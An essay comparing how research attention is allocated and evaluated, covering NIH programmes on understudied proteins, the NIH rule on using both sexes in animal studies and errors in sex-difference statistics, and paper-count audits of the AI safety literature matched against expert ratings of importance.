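Counts for the whole literature don't help much either. The University of Eastern Finland's *Kinase Target Watch article series highlights therapeutic opportunities* reports 90,000 publications on the kinase EGFR and nine on HIPK4. Rocha and colleagues found that the protein clusters best known in 2010 gained the most publications afterwards, which shows that the field as a whole still favours well-known proteins. But 162 kinases are less than 1% of human proteins, so attention to them could have doubled without noticeably changing the totals.

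The development levels have a different problem, because a programme can raise them without attracting any outside scientists. According to Sharma, a Tdark protein must meet at least two of three conditions: very few publications, fewer than three notes on its function, and fewer than 50 available antibodies. A protein can therefore leave the category if suppliers make more antibodies, and a kinase moves up to Tchem by definition if IDG's own chemists make a molecule that binds it tightly enough. This makes the levels a reasonable measure of what the programme made but a poor measure of whether anybody used it.

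### Why a before-and-after count misleads

The simplest evaluation, counting papers on the chosen proteins before and after the programme, would almost certainly show a rise, because nearly every protein's literature grows. By Phan and colleagues' count, the median protein's total grew two and a half times between 2013 and 2022, so a neglected protein whose total grew by the same factor under IDG would look like a success when it had only kept pace with the median.

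Little-known proteins also become better known without special help. The share of human protein clusters with a knownness score of 2 or less fell from 43% to 23% in ten years. IDG can't explain most of this drop, because it made tools for only about a hundred proteins. Rocha and colleagues saw the same thing happen to their own list of genes, which they had chosen because nobody understood them. Before they finished, other scientists had shown that one of the genes encodes a protein from a group that restrains cell growth. Others turned out to be versions of genes behind a human disease of the cilia, the tiny hairs that clear the airways.

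Choosing proteins because their counts are low also makes attention appear to grow when it hasn't. Suppose 1,000 proteins each attract three papers a year on average, with some variation due to chance. In any one year, about 200 will have one paper or none, averaging 0.75. The next year, those 200 will average three, four times as many, although their underlying rate hasn't changed. IDG's publication scores covered more than one year, which makes this effect smaller. But its rule about grants creates a similar problem, since a protein with no R01 grants can only stay at zero or gain one.

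An evaluator can remove much of this error by subtracting the change in similar proteins that the programme left alone:

$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Here $T$ is the average number of papers a year on the chosen proteins and $C$ is the average for the comparison group. If the chosen proteins go from four papers a year to nine while the comparison group goes from four to seven, the programme's estimated effect is two extra papers a year, not five. Murray and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the patented mice.

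Finding a fair comparison group for IDG is difficult. The understudied members of other families are harder to drug, and some, such as the solute carriers, had their own programmes. An evaluator could compare understudied kinases that have an inhibitor with those that don't, but chemists often had the inhibitor because the kinase resembled a popular one. Even the list of understudied kinases depends on the criteria used. Koch and Bajorath (2025), in *Identifying and evaluating understudied protein kinases using biological and chemical criteria*, and Kullmann, Koch and Bajorath (2026), in *Categorization of Protein Kinases by Combining Data from Cell Biology*, are still working out how to compile it.

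The small grants may offer the best chance of a fair retrospective test of whether funding moved attention. Reviewers score applications, so the NIH could compare the proteins in applications that narrowly won funding with those in applications that narrowly missed it. With 98 awards, only a large effect would show up.

### A trial that would settle it

A funder could find out whether a whole programme moves attention by choosing at random which proteins to support. Before spending anything, it would list every eligible protein and pair each one with another from the same family that has a similar number of recent papers, similar genetic links to disease and an equally usable counterpart in mice. A coin toss would decide which of the two gets the compounds, cell lines and mice. Ten years later, evaluators would count papers on each protein by scientists with no money from the programme, using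 a rule fixed at the start.

The number of proteins needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the effect on the natural logarithm of a protein's growth in papers and $\sigma$ is how much that growth varies between proteins. Nobody seems to have published $\sigma$ for neglected proteins. If it is 1, the trial needs about 100 proteins in each group to detect a 50% increase and about 480 to detect a 20% increase. IDG made tools for slightly more than 100 proteins, so it was big enough to have answered the question if its effect was large. Good matching would reduce $\sigma$ and the number needed.

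Some of the programme's effects would still leak into the control group, because a compound made for one kinase often binds related kinases, which could be in that group. This would make the programme look less effective than it was. The programme could also look more effective than it was if scientists who took up its proteins gave up equally neglected ones outside it. To detect that, evaluators would have to check what the scientists had worked on before. A positive result would show only that attention can be moved. Learning whether the newly studied proteins were worth the effort would take longer, since the medicines that began with research on yeast and worms took decades to develop.

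### The programmes in 2026

| Programme | What it offers scientists | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illuminating the Druggable Genome | Tools for neglected members of three families, small grants | Funding ended in 2023 |
| Pharos | Data on every human protein | Still online, with a new release in May |
| Target 2035 | Open compounds for most human proteins | Nine years from its deadline |
| Understudied Proteins Initiative | Basic data linking unknown proteins to known ones | Unclear |
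| Unknome | A ranking of proteins by how little is known | Other scientists are reusing its gene list |

The NIH Common Fund now keeps IDG's web pages as an archive, and its *Funding Opportunities* page lists no open calls. The NIH's last grant for coordinating the programme's data ran out in September 2025. The small-grant format has continued after the programme, as the NIH has reissued a call for pilot projects on understudied proteins in rare diseases (NIH's *Pilot Projects Investigating Understudied Proteins Associated with Rare Diseases*).

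At least one other project has used the Unknome's gene list. *A machine learning classifier to identify and prioritise genes*, a 2026 study of heart development in mice, had made predictions for counterparts of 74% of the fly genes. It proposes testing its own candidates in the same way. The Unknome's scores also depend on curators who enter findings from papers in the Gene Ontology. Rocha and colleagues warn that errors in these records could hide how much remains unknown. Cuts to curation would have the opposite effect, making genes look neglected after they had been studied.

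## Male-only animals and the NIH rule on sex, before and after

Through Illuminating the Druggable Genome, the NIH offered tools and small grants in the hope that scientists would study neglected proteins. To reduce the number of studies that use only male animals, it relied instead on its 2016 rule on sex as a biological variable, and reviewers can mark down applications that don't comply. Researchers have audited the sex of laboratory animals several times, from years before the rule until 2025, so there is more evidence about this rule than about any programme on understudied proteins.

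### How common male-only studies were

*Sex bias in neuroscience and biomedical research* (Beery and Zucker, 2011) examined research on mammals published in 2009 in ten fields of biology. It found a bias towards males in eight of them. The bias was worst in neuroscience, which had 5.5 male-only studies for every female-only one. Over the previous half-century, the bias had grown in animal studies and shrunk in human studies. A 1993 law required NIH-funded clinical research to include women, but no similar rule required animal studies to include females.

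Judging how much research attention each sex deserves is simpler than judging this for each gene, because about half of all people are female, and for some diseases most patients are. *Battle of the sexes* (Graham, 2023) cites an analysis of the 2009 literature which found that scientists used males more often than females even to study conditions that are more common in females. Graham's own team found that males were the only animals used in more than two thirds of the 2021 animal studies on fear, anxiety and stress, which affect women about twice as often as men.

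According to *Unmasking the Adverse Impacts of Sex Bias on Science*, early experimenters thought that female rats varied more than males in learning tests, and in the 1960s prominent publications advised scientists to use one sex to reduce variability and the number of animals needed. By the late 1970s many studies had found differences between the sexes, which could have been a reason to study both, but scientists mostly went on using males.

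### Whether females are more variable

The usual excuse for leaving out females is the oestrous cycle, a hormonal cycle that lasts four or five days in mice and rats. The concern is that hormones change a female's behaviour from day to day, so females give noisier data and an experiment needs more of them. The number of animals needed does grow with the square of the variability, so this concern would have some merit if females varied more than males.

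Several teams have tested whether female animals are more variable than males. *How to study the impact of sex and gender in medical research* (McGregor, Hasnain and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2014 meta-analysis in which Prendergast, Onishi and Zucker compared male and female mice, ignoring the stage of the females' estrous cycle. Females were no more variable than males on any type of trait, and males were more variable on several.

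Becker, Prendergast and Liang (2016), in *Female rats are not more variable than male rats*, did the same for rats. They extracted more than 6,000 pairs of measurements from 311 neuroscience articles that had studied both sexes. For each pair they calculated the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which makes it possible to compare the variability of measures as different as running speed and the amount of a chemical in the brain. Variability did not differ between the sexes for behaviour, electrical recordings, brain chemistry or brain anatomy. In the 26 articles that recorded the stage of the oestrous cycle, females did not vary more than males at any stage.

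Females did vary more on measurements outside the brain, mainly organ weights and the levels of substances in organs and blood. Becker and colleagues also divided the female coefficient by the sum of the two sexes' coefficients, which gives 0.5 if they are equal. For the non-brain measurements this averaged 0.53, which means the female coefficient was about 13% higher. An experimenter would therefore need very roughly 28% more females than males for the same precision. The extra animals are a real burden, but they are needed for only a minority of measurements, and the difference is too small to explain why scientists avoided females altogether. The articles came largely from searches for research on sex differences, so they may overrepresent laboratories that are used to working with females.

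For *Mouse spontaneous behavior reflects individual variation rather than estrous state*, Levy, Hunter and colleagues (2023) filmed male and female mice exploring an open arena on 15 consecutive days. They used a machine-learning program to break the movement into components such as rearing and running. Males varied more than females, both from one mouse to another and from day to day in the same mouse. Each mouse's habits were stable enough for the program to identify individual mice with over 80% accuracy. The stage of the oestrous cycle explained much less of the behaviour than the identity of the mouse did.

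Levy and colleagues used a single strain, C57BL/6J, which the estrous cycle may affect less than it affects other strains. According to *Behavior Testing in Rodents*, the stage of the cycle affected BALB/cByJ mice in three of a set of tests, including the open field, but C57BL/6J mice in only one. Other experiments found that the cycle affects spatial memory in C57BL/6 females. These effects don't make females more variable than males overall, because males vary for other reasons.

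Small studies add little to the meta-analyses. In *The influence of sex difference on behavior and adult hippocampal neurogenesis*, males and females differed significantly in variance on only one of 23 test results, on which males varied more. Chance alone would produce about one such difference. The study also appears to have used only 12 animals of each sex, so one sex's variance had to be about 3.5 times the other's to reach significance.

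The evidence is strong enough to reject greater female variability as a general reason for using only males, at least in neuroscience. Levy and colleagues suggest that a laboratory that can afford only one sex for a study of exploration should choose females. Graham thinks this repeats the mistake in the other direction. She would choose the sex for which the question matters more, even if that sex is more variable. Her objection also applies to the old argument for males. A uniform sample makes an experiment easier, but precision in one sex doesn't help much if the result is supposed to hold for both.

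### What the male default cost

In 2015 a team led by Jeffrey Mogil, a neuroscientist at McGill University, reported that male mice use immune cells called microglia to pass on pain signals and female mice do not. According to Undark's *The Future of Sex as a Biological Variable in Health Research*, blocking the microglia did not suppress pain in females. A laboratory that used only males would have missed this difference and concluded that microglia carry pain signals in mice generally. If men and women differ in the same way, which an experiment on mice doesn't show, a company might then have developed a drug that could not work in women.

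The microglia result also shows why comparing average outcomes isn't enough. McGregor and colleagues describe a class of sex differences in which males and females reach the same outcome through different mechanisms. A scientist who measured only how much pain each sex felt could find no difference and still be wrong about what a drug would do.

Campaigners for sex-inclusive research often cite examples from medicine that are weaker evidence for their case. Women clear the sleeping pill zolpidem from their blood more slowly than men, and in 2013 the FDA recommended different doses for the two sexes. Researchers found this difference in people, and nothing in this case suggests that studying female mice would have revealed it. Slower clearance isn't itself a harm, and Undark says only that it might leave women at higher risk of drowsiness the next day. The pharmacologist David Greenblatt and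 colleagues argued in 2019 that the evidence did not justify a lower dose for women, and that lowering the dose might leave their insomnia undertreated.

NIH's *Advance the understanding of mechanisms regulating sex differences in response to exercise* (2026), a page posted in August, repeats another common claim, that 80% of the drugs withdrawn from the American market between 1997 and 2000 "were removed due to adverse effects observed in women". The figure goes back to a 2001 report by Congress's investigators, who looked at ten withdrawn drugs and made the weaker claim that eight posed greater health risks for women than for men. Doctors had prescribed four of the eight more often to women, which may be why more women were harmed. We also can't tell from a count of withdrawn drugs whether tests on female animals would have caught the problem.

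*The male default prevails in biomedical research* (Swift-Gallant, Galea and Cahill, 2026) gives a newer example, the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab. In its main trial the drug slowed cognitive decline by 27% overall, but by 43% in men and 12% in women. The investigators published the figures for each sex in a supplement to the trial report in 2022, although Swift-Gallant and colleagues say that the original analysis masked the difference and a later one revealed it. A 2025 reanalysis by Andrews and colleagues concluded that the difference is probably real. But the trial included both men and women, so the example is about how scientists analyse and publicise results, and is not evidence of the harm done by using only male animals.

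Nobody seems to have estimated the total harm from studying only male animals. Doing so would require knowing how often a result from males is wrong for females, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the NIH's large study of exercise in rats, scientists found some sex difference in every organ they examined, though its size varied a lot between organs. But Olivier, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*, think that effects truly specific to one sex are probably rare in biomedicine. Both could be true if males and females often differ somewhat in how strongly they respond but seldom in whether they respond at all.

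### What the rule requires

In 2014 the NIH's director, Francis Collins, and the head of its women's health office, Janine Clayton, announced in *Nature* that the agency would act on the overuse of male animals and cells. The resulting rule took effect on 25 January 2016. According to *Evaluating sex as a biological variable in preclinical research* (Tannenbaum, Schwarz and colleagues, 2016), applicants must explain how they will consider sex in the design, analysis and reporting of studies on people and other vertebrates. They need a strong justification for studying only one sex, such as that the study is about prostate cancer.

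The rule requires less than many scientists think. According to *The Integration of Sex and Gender Considerations Into Biomedical Research*, applicants don't have to look for sex differences. They also don't have to use enough animals to detect a difference. Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney (2021) point out in *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* that applicants don't have to compare males directly with females either.

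Including both sexes therefore need not require more animals. A laboratory that planned to give a drug to 20 male mice and a placebo to 20 other males could instead use 10 males and 10 females in each group. If the analysis allows for a difference between the sexes' averages, the estimate of the drug's effect will be about as precise as with males alone, provided that the two sexes vary to a similar degree and respond similarly to the drug.

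Debarnot and Fouré (2026), in *The new paradox of women's health research*, describe interviews with 14 heads of laboratories, some of whom believed they had to measure hormones, track reproductive cycles or use much larger samples. Debarnot and Fouré themselves recruited only men for a study of how sleep affects recovery from muscle damage, because they decided that including women would require more hormonal testing than they could afford. They worry that rising standards for research on women may discourage people from doing it, but acknowledge that nobody has shown this to be happening.

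### Audits before and after

Scientists' habits were already changing before 2016. In *Problems and Progress regarding Sex Bias and Omission in Neuroscience Research*, Will, Proaño and colleagues (2017) read 6,636 articles on mice or rats published in six leading journals from 2010 to 2014. The share that used both sexes rose from 17% to 35%, but the share that used only males also rose, from 31% to 40%. Will and colleagues conclude that the bias was still present.

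The second rise is probably an artefact of better reporting. In 2010, 47% of the articles did not report the animals' sex, but by 2014 only 19% did not. Among articles that did report it, the male-only share fell from 58% to 49%. Unless the articles that did not report sex were unusual, male-only research was becoming less common, though it was still much more common than female-only research, which stayed at 5% or 6% of all articles. In 2014, 58% of the articles on rats used only males, compared with 29% of those on mice.

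*A 10-year follow-up study of sex inclusion in the biological sciences* (Woitowich, Beery and Woodruff, 2020) repeated Beery and Zucker's audit for 2019 in nine of the ten fields, using the first 20 eligible articles of the year from most of the 34 journals, 720 in all. The share of articles using both sexes had risen from 28% to 49%. It rose from 29% to 63% in neuroscience and from 16% to 46% in immunology. In pharmacology it fell from 33% to 29%, and there were still nearly six male-only studies for each female-only one.

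Of the articles that used both sexes, 42% analysed the results by sex in 2019, compared with 50% in 2009. The fall could be due to chance, and because more articles included both sexes, the share of all articles that both included them and analysed the results by sex rose from about 14% to 21%. Only 30 of the 720 articles gave any reason for leaving out a sex or an analysis by sex, and eight of these cited fear of extra variability.

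Warden, Woitowich and colleagues audited 574 papers published between 2017 and 2024, each from a different standard NIH research grant. According to Northwestern University's *Fewer than half of NIH-funded studies break down findings by sex*, 61% used both sexes, and 44% of those analysed or reported the results by sex. Swift-Gallant and colleagues read all 513 articles in *Nature* in 2025 that involved people, other vertebrates or cell lines. Of the 513, 63% included both sexes, but only 7.4% treated sex as a variable worth studying in its own right in at least some analyses.

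| Sample | Papers | Used both sexes | Of those, analysed by sex | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fields, 2009 | 841 | 28% | 50% | 14% |
| Neuroscience on mice and rats, 2014 | part of 6,636 | 35% | about 14% | 5% |
| Nine fields, 2019 | 720 | 49% | 42% | 21% |
| NIH-funded, 2017–2024 | 574 | 61% | 44% | 27% |
| *Nature*, 2025 | 513 | 63% | 12% | 7% |

The table as a whole can't be read as a trend, because only the 2009 audit and its 2019 follow-up covered nearly the same fields and journals with nearly the same method. Northwestern University nevertheless described 61% as "up from 49% in 2019" in its announcement. The 49% comes from papers in 34 journals, whoever funded them, and the 61% comes only from papers with a particular kind of NIH grant. The second group might have had a higher share all along.

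The auditors also define analysis differently. Woitowich and colleagues counted papers that reported results for each sex separately or included sex as a covariate, which means adjusting for sex without studying it. Swift-Gallant and colleagues did not count covariates. If they had, 17% of the *Nature* articles with both sexes would have qualified instead of 12%, still far below 42%, so the definition explains only part of the gap.

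A study can be counted as using both sexes without using both throughout. In 58 of the *Nature* articles, the authors started with both sexes and then went back to one, and in 18 they did some experiments on males and others on females. Woitowich and colleagues would also have counted these articles as using both sexes. Some authors in *Nature* still gave the female cycle as a reason for using only males. *Nature* published 54 male-only studies and 46 female-only ones, but about half of the female-only studies concerned conditions that only females have, such as ovarian disorders. Leaving out conditions specific to one sex, there were 48 male-only studies and 24 female-only ones, so the male default was still there in 2025.

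### Whether the rule caused the change

The rise from 28% to 49% is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, a weakness it shares with counts of papers on understudied proteins. The NIH rule came into force during that decade, but other changes may also have contributed. The Canadian government's health research funder began asking applicants about sex in 2010, a widely used set of reporting guidelines for animal experiments came out the same year, and *Nature* introduced a checklist in 2013. Will and colleagues' figures show that neuroscientists had begun to change their practice before the NIH required it.

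If the rule itself had a large direct effect, papers with NIH money should have improved more than others. Mamlouk and colleagues' 2020 analysis of neuroscience papers, cited by Woitowich and colleagues, found that sex bias varied with the kind of animal and the journal but not with reported NIH funding. This counts against a large direct effect but doesn't rule out an indirect one, because scientists and funders elsewhere may have followed the NIH's lead, as Mogil believes they did. In a 2020 survey mentioned in Undark, more than a third of American scientists said they had changed their study designs to comply.

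Rechlin, Splinter and colleagues (2022), in *An analysis of neuroscience and psychiatry papers published from 2009 and 2019*, found that the percentage of papers including both sexes was 30% higher in 2019 than in 2009. But the share of single-sex papers did not change significantly, and across the two years there were about eight male-only papers for each female-only one. The NIH rule probably had some effect on whether scientists include females, but the audits can't show how much. The evidence that it changed how they analyse the results is much weaker.

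### Inferring a difference from separate tests

Scientists who include both sexes often test each one separately. If the treatment has a statistically significant effect in males but not in females, they report a sex-specific effect, a mistake that Olivier and colleagues call the "difference in sex-specific significance" error.

Suppose a laboratory tests a painkiller on mice of both sexes and measures relief on some scale. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in each estimate, and the p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true value were zero.

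| | Estimate | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in males | 10 | 4 | 0.01 |
| Effect in females | 6 | 4 | 0.13 |
| Difference between the two effects | 4 | 5.7 | 0.48 |
| Average effect in both sexes | 8 | 2.8 | 0.005 |

With the usual threshold of 0.05, the drug "works" in males and "doesn't work" in females. But the females also improved, and the estimate for them is merely less certain to be above zero. To find out whether the drug works better in males, the scientist has to test the difference itself:

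$$z = \frac{d_m - d_f}{\sqrt{SE_m^2 + SE_f^2}} = \frac{10 - 6}{\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2}} \approx 0.71$$

Here $d_m$ and $d_f$ are the effects in males and females, and $SE_m$ and $SE_f$ are their standard errors. Statisticians call this comparison a test of the interaction between sex and treatment. If the drug worked equally well in both sexes, a difference this size would arise by chance about half the time. The best summary is that the drug works, with no good evidence that its effect differs by sex.

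The error can also hide a real difference. If the effect were 6 in males and −6 in females, neither would be significant alone, and a scientist who tested each sex separately would report that the drug does nothing. But the difference between the two effects would be 12, which is significant (p = 0.03).

The experiments that the rule encourages are very likely to produce false differences between the sexes. Let $w$ be the chance that a test in one sex detects an effect that is equally strong in both. The chance that exactly one of the two tests is significant is $2w(1-w)$. If a laboratory's male-only experiments had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and it now divides the same number of animals between the sexes, each test has only about a 51% chance. Exactly one test will then be significant about half the time, even though the sexes respond identically. Testing the difference directly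 would give a false alarm only 5% of the time.

A direct test for a sex difference has low statistical power. In the example, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the average effect, so a laboratory would need about four times as many animals to detect a sex difference as to detect an average effect of the same size. Most studies that include both sexes without adding animals will be too small to detect such a difference, so a non-significant result does not show that the sexes respond alike.

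Olivier and colleagues looked for the error in articles whose main finding was a sex difference. They sampled 200 of the 1,341 articles they found on the brain and behaviour from 2019 to 2023 with phrases such as "sex-specific" in the title. In only 48 (24%) had the authors compared the effect between the sexes and found a significant difference. In 111 (55.5%), the authors relied on separate tests for each sex. In another 18, the authors ran the right test, found no significant difference and claimed one in the title anyway. Most of the rest did not report the result of the test.

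Articles on people had a higher share of properly supported claims than articles on other animals (34% against 15%). Neuroscience had the lowest share of any field, 18%, and produces by far the most titles of this kind. Articles with unsupported claims appeared in equally prestigious journals and received as many citations as those with supported claims.

This does not mean that three quarters of claimed sex differences are false. Olivier and colleagues call the conclusions premature, since most of the researchers never ran the test that could have confirmed or refuted them. In a separate study, Kastrati and colleagues ran the missing comparisons for 66 such claims from meta-analyses of clinical trials and found support for 27 (41%). The 24% also doesn't describe all research on both sexes. Testing each sex separately produces many false differences, and authors are more likely to put a difference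 in the title than its absence, so a sample of titles will overrepresent this error.

It is harder to say how far the rule is to blame, because all the articles in the sample came out after it and there is no earlier rate to compare. But Olivier and colleagues note that some training material from the NIH and its Canadian counterpart endorses separate tests. The Canadian course describes tests of the interaction as less "intuitive" and harder to calculate. Many journals also follow guidelines that ask authors to present data for each sex separately, which is reasonable in itself but invites readers and authors to compare the two p-values. Between 2005 and 2025, the number of neuroscience titles claiming a sex-dependent effect grew more than fivefold relative to all the papers in the fields Olivier and colleagues tracked.

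The audits of inclusion can't detect the problem and may even count it in a paper's favour. Woitowich and colleagues count a paper as having analysed its data by sex even if it tests males and females separately and draws the wrong conclusion. A rising score on that measure therefore doesn't necessarily mean better knowledge of how the sexes differ.

### The rule since 2025

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that recognises only two sexes and tells federal agencies to remove wording that promotes "gender ideology". Within days the NIH's web page on the rule was inaccessible. In February, *NIH appears to archive policy requiring female animals in studies* (López Lloreda, 2025) reported that the NIH had labelled several pages about the rule as historic documents. Two days later the agency took the label off the main page but left it on the guidance. It gave no official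 explanation.

An NIH employee who spoke anonymously to Undark said that the women's health office had used the word "gender" throughout its material on the rule, and that staff took everything down to be safe. The requirement to consider male and female animals remained in place, and the employee said the removals had nothing to do with it. By the employee's account, about 800 pages were still missing more than a year later, although a legal settlement announced in September 2025 required the government to restore some of its health pages.

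NIH pages support this. The agency's August 2026 notice on exercise research cites the rule and encourages studies consistent with it. This month, the home page of the NIH Office of Research on Women's Health again links to a page on sex as a biological variable.

It is less clear whether reviewers still enforce the rule. López Lloreda notes that any change would show up in the panels that review grant applications. Some scientists have become wary of complying because federal agencies have circulated lists of words to avoid that include "female" and "women" but not "male". Margaret McCarthy, who studies sex differences in the developing brain, told Undark that she now chooses her words more carefully in NIH applications. If others respond by dropping females from their plans, audits will not show it until many papers from grants awarded since 2025 have appeared.

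## Which lessons carry over to AI alignment research

Auditors of animal research could compare the share of male-only studies with a population that is half female. Several groups have audited research on AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment, but they have no agreed figure to compare their counts with.

### Audits of the AI safety literature

The largest audit is *Whose Safety?*, which covers 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. It used a language model to identify 2,182 safety papers from their titles and abstracts. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% over the period.

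The three largest topics are interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (761 papers); red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave (422); and alignment training, which adjusts a model's behaviour (398). Four topics closer to the catastrophes that many people in the field fear have 28 papers in total. These are scheming and deception (14); tests for dangerous capabilities (11); control, which means using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm (2); and biological risk (1).

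Counting only these 28 papers understates the work on such topics, because a lot of safety research appears in company reports, preprints and blog posts. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly guide that also covers preprints and forum posts, lists 30 papers just on testing whether models can act autonomously, could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, or understand their own situation. Its categories don't exactly match those of *Whose Safety?*, but a topic with few conference papers may have many elsewhere.

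Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five AI companies with six American universities. From 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, they identified 1,178 on safety and reliability. The companies' safety work was mostly about aligning and testing models before release. A search of all the papers for words connected with risks after release, such as misinformation, medicine, finance and persuasion, matched only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers. Just 22 papers dealt with how models influence people's behaviour, and none covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

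The 4% figure makes the gap look larger than it is, because it is a share of all generative AI papers, and safety research of every kind made up only 16% of the companies' output. A keyword search also misses papers that describe the same risks in other words. Still, *Brainrot* (2026) found a similar gap with a different method. Of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, ten concerned threats to cognitive and mental health, such as addiction and the loss of skills.

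The AI field's nearest equivalent of the WEIRD problem is its focus on English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found a large and growing gap in research attention between English and every other language. Even widely used languages with plenty of data got little attention. They also found that papers on English document their language poorly, much as many animal studies failed to state the animals' sex. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) left out papers that studied only English, but English still dominated the rest, partly because papers on languages such as Yoruba or Bengali often include English for comparison.

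The audits reach different conclusions about what the field neglects. Strauss and colleagues think that concern about human extinction has helped to draw companies away from everyday harms. *Whose Safety?* finds that conference papers seldom deal with catastrophic risks, but also that only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups. Its definition of safety puts most research on discrimination in a separate category, ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the vocabulary of safety and ethics papers and found that only the safety papers use words for catastrophic risk, while effects on workers and the environment appear much more often in the ethics papers. Each audit can therefore find neglect by its own standard, and counting papers can't show which standard is right.

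### The charge of streetlighting and the replies

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* explains the streetlight effect in alignment research mainly by selection. In his example, a newcomer called Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Another newcomer, Bob, works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. He produces some toy results, feels that he is making progress and keeps his funding. As this happens repeatedly, the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not his problem matters. Wentworth adds that people also avoid a hard problem when they see no way to start on it. He would recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc.

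Wentworth accepts that, under his selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones. He says that his post takes streetlighting as given and leaves the argument for it to other writing. One reviewer objected that the post mostly expresses a taste for physics-style theory and that in many fields most work is poor, but agreed that people at AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy. A more favourable reviewer found the description of streetlighting insightful but thought that researchers with good taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity.

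The selection story, in which researchers who choose harder problems are more likely to leave the field, resembles the claim that hiring favours scientists who avoid risky work. Both are hard to test because the people who are filtered out leave no papers behind. A funder could test the selection story by following everyone who received a first grant, recording which problem each chose, and checking whether those on the harder problems left sooner. Someone would still need to know which problems matter.

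### Finding a benchmark for importance

The first lesson from genetics is to compare how much attention a topic gets with an independent measure of its importance. Alignment research has no measure comparable to genome-wide association studies, and the best substitute so far is a survey.

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 did so. Respondents rated only areas they knew. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. They also rated tractability, meaning whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress.

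Setting these ratings beside the counts from *Whose Safety?* gives a rough version of the geneticists' comparison. The survey's areas are narrower than the conference topics, so the two match only loosely.

| Conference topic | Papers | Closest area in the survey | Importance (raters) | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 |
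| Interpretability | 761 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 |
| Red-teaming | 422 | Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 (4) | 3.25 |
| Alignment training | 398 | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 3.10 (10) | 2.80 |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 | Multi-agent security | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | Evaluating deception, scheming and related abilities | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 |
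| Dangerous capabilities | 11 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 |
| Control | 2 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 |

The topics with few papers mostly got higher ratings for importance, which supports the claim that research effort is misallocated. They also got higher ratings for tractability, which a simple streetlight effect would not predict. If experts are right that $10 million would go further on scheming than on circuit analysis, conference authors are not avoiding scheming because it is intractable in general. It may still be hard for a doctoral student who needs a conference paper and has no access to the most capable models. Or the work may appear outside conferences. O'Brien and colleagues note that companies, government institutes and a few non-profit organisations already test for dangerous capabilities.

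The survey does not show a meaningful difference between Alice's problem and Bob's, given how few people rated each. Eliciting latent knowledge scored 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability from eight raters, and debate scored 4.10 and 3.50 from ten.

These ratings come from very few people. The four who rated deception and scheming gave it an average of 4.75, while the seven who rated feature and circuit analysis gave it 3.43 but disagreed strongly with one another. The gap is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. An agreement scale also can't show that one area matters three times as much as another, so we can't use the ratings to calculate how many papers each area should have.

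The survey is also less independent of attention than it looks. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who were first author on a well-known paper in each area, and respondents chose which areas to rate, so people probably rated their own subjects. The ranking excluded areas with fewer than three ratings, which removed 29 of the 105, including every area under fairness, privacy, accountability and ethics. Geneticists have the same problem with expert-compiled lists of disease genes. The headline ranking also multiplies importance by tractability, which may be sensible for a funder choosing grants but would hide a streetlight effect because it rewards ease of study.

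Records of actual harm are a second possible benchmark. Strauss and colleagues suggest using lawsuits to identify which risks need urgent research. By their count, AI developers face nearly 30 copyright lawsuits, while their sample contains about five papers on the subject. Other lawsuits allege that Character.ai's chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Such records don't depend on researchers' opinions, but they depend on somebody noticing the harm, and often on press coverage or a plaintiff who can afford a lawyer. They also leave out harms that haven't happened yet, so a benchmark built from past lawsuits would give almost no weight to the risk of an AI system helping to cause a pandemic, however likely that was.

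A better benchmark would sample what models do without first deciding what to look for. Ideally, reviewers would check a random sample of real conversations and agent tasks for harm of any kind, though only the AI companies hold that data. Like a genome scan, this would pick up problems that nobody had thought to study, but it would miss rare ones. If reviewers found no case of some behaviour in a million randomly chosen conversations, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, which is 3,000 cases a month for a product with a billion monthly conversations. The benchmark would also fail to catch a model that behaved well until it had more power.

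### Testing whether findings transfer

The second lesson is to test a convenient system on a sample of findings before relying on it. Alignment researchers' convenient systems include small models in place of frontier models (the most capable available), English in place of all languages, and questions about behaviour in place of behaviour itself.

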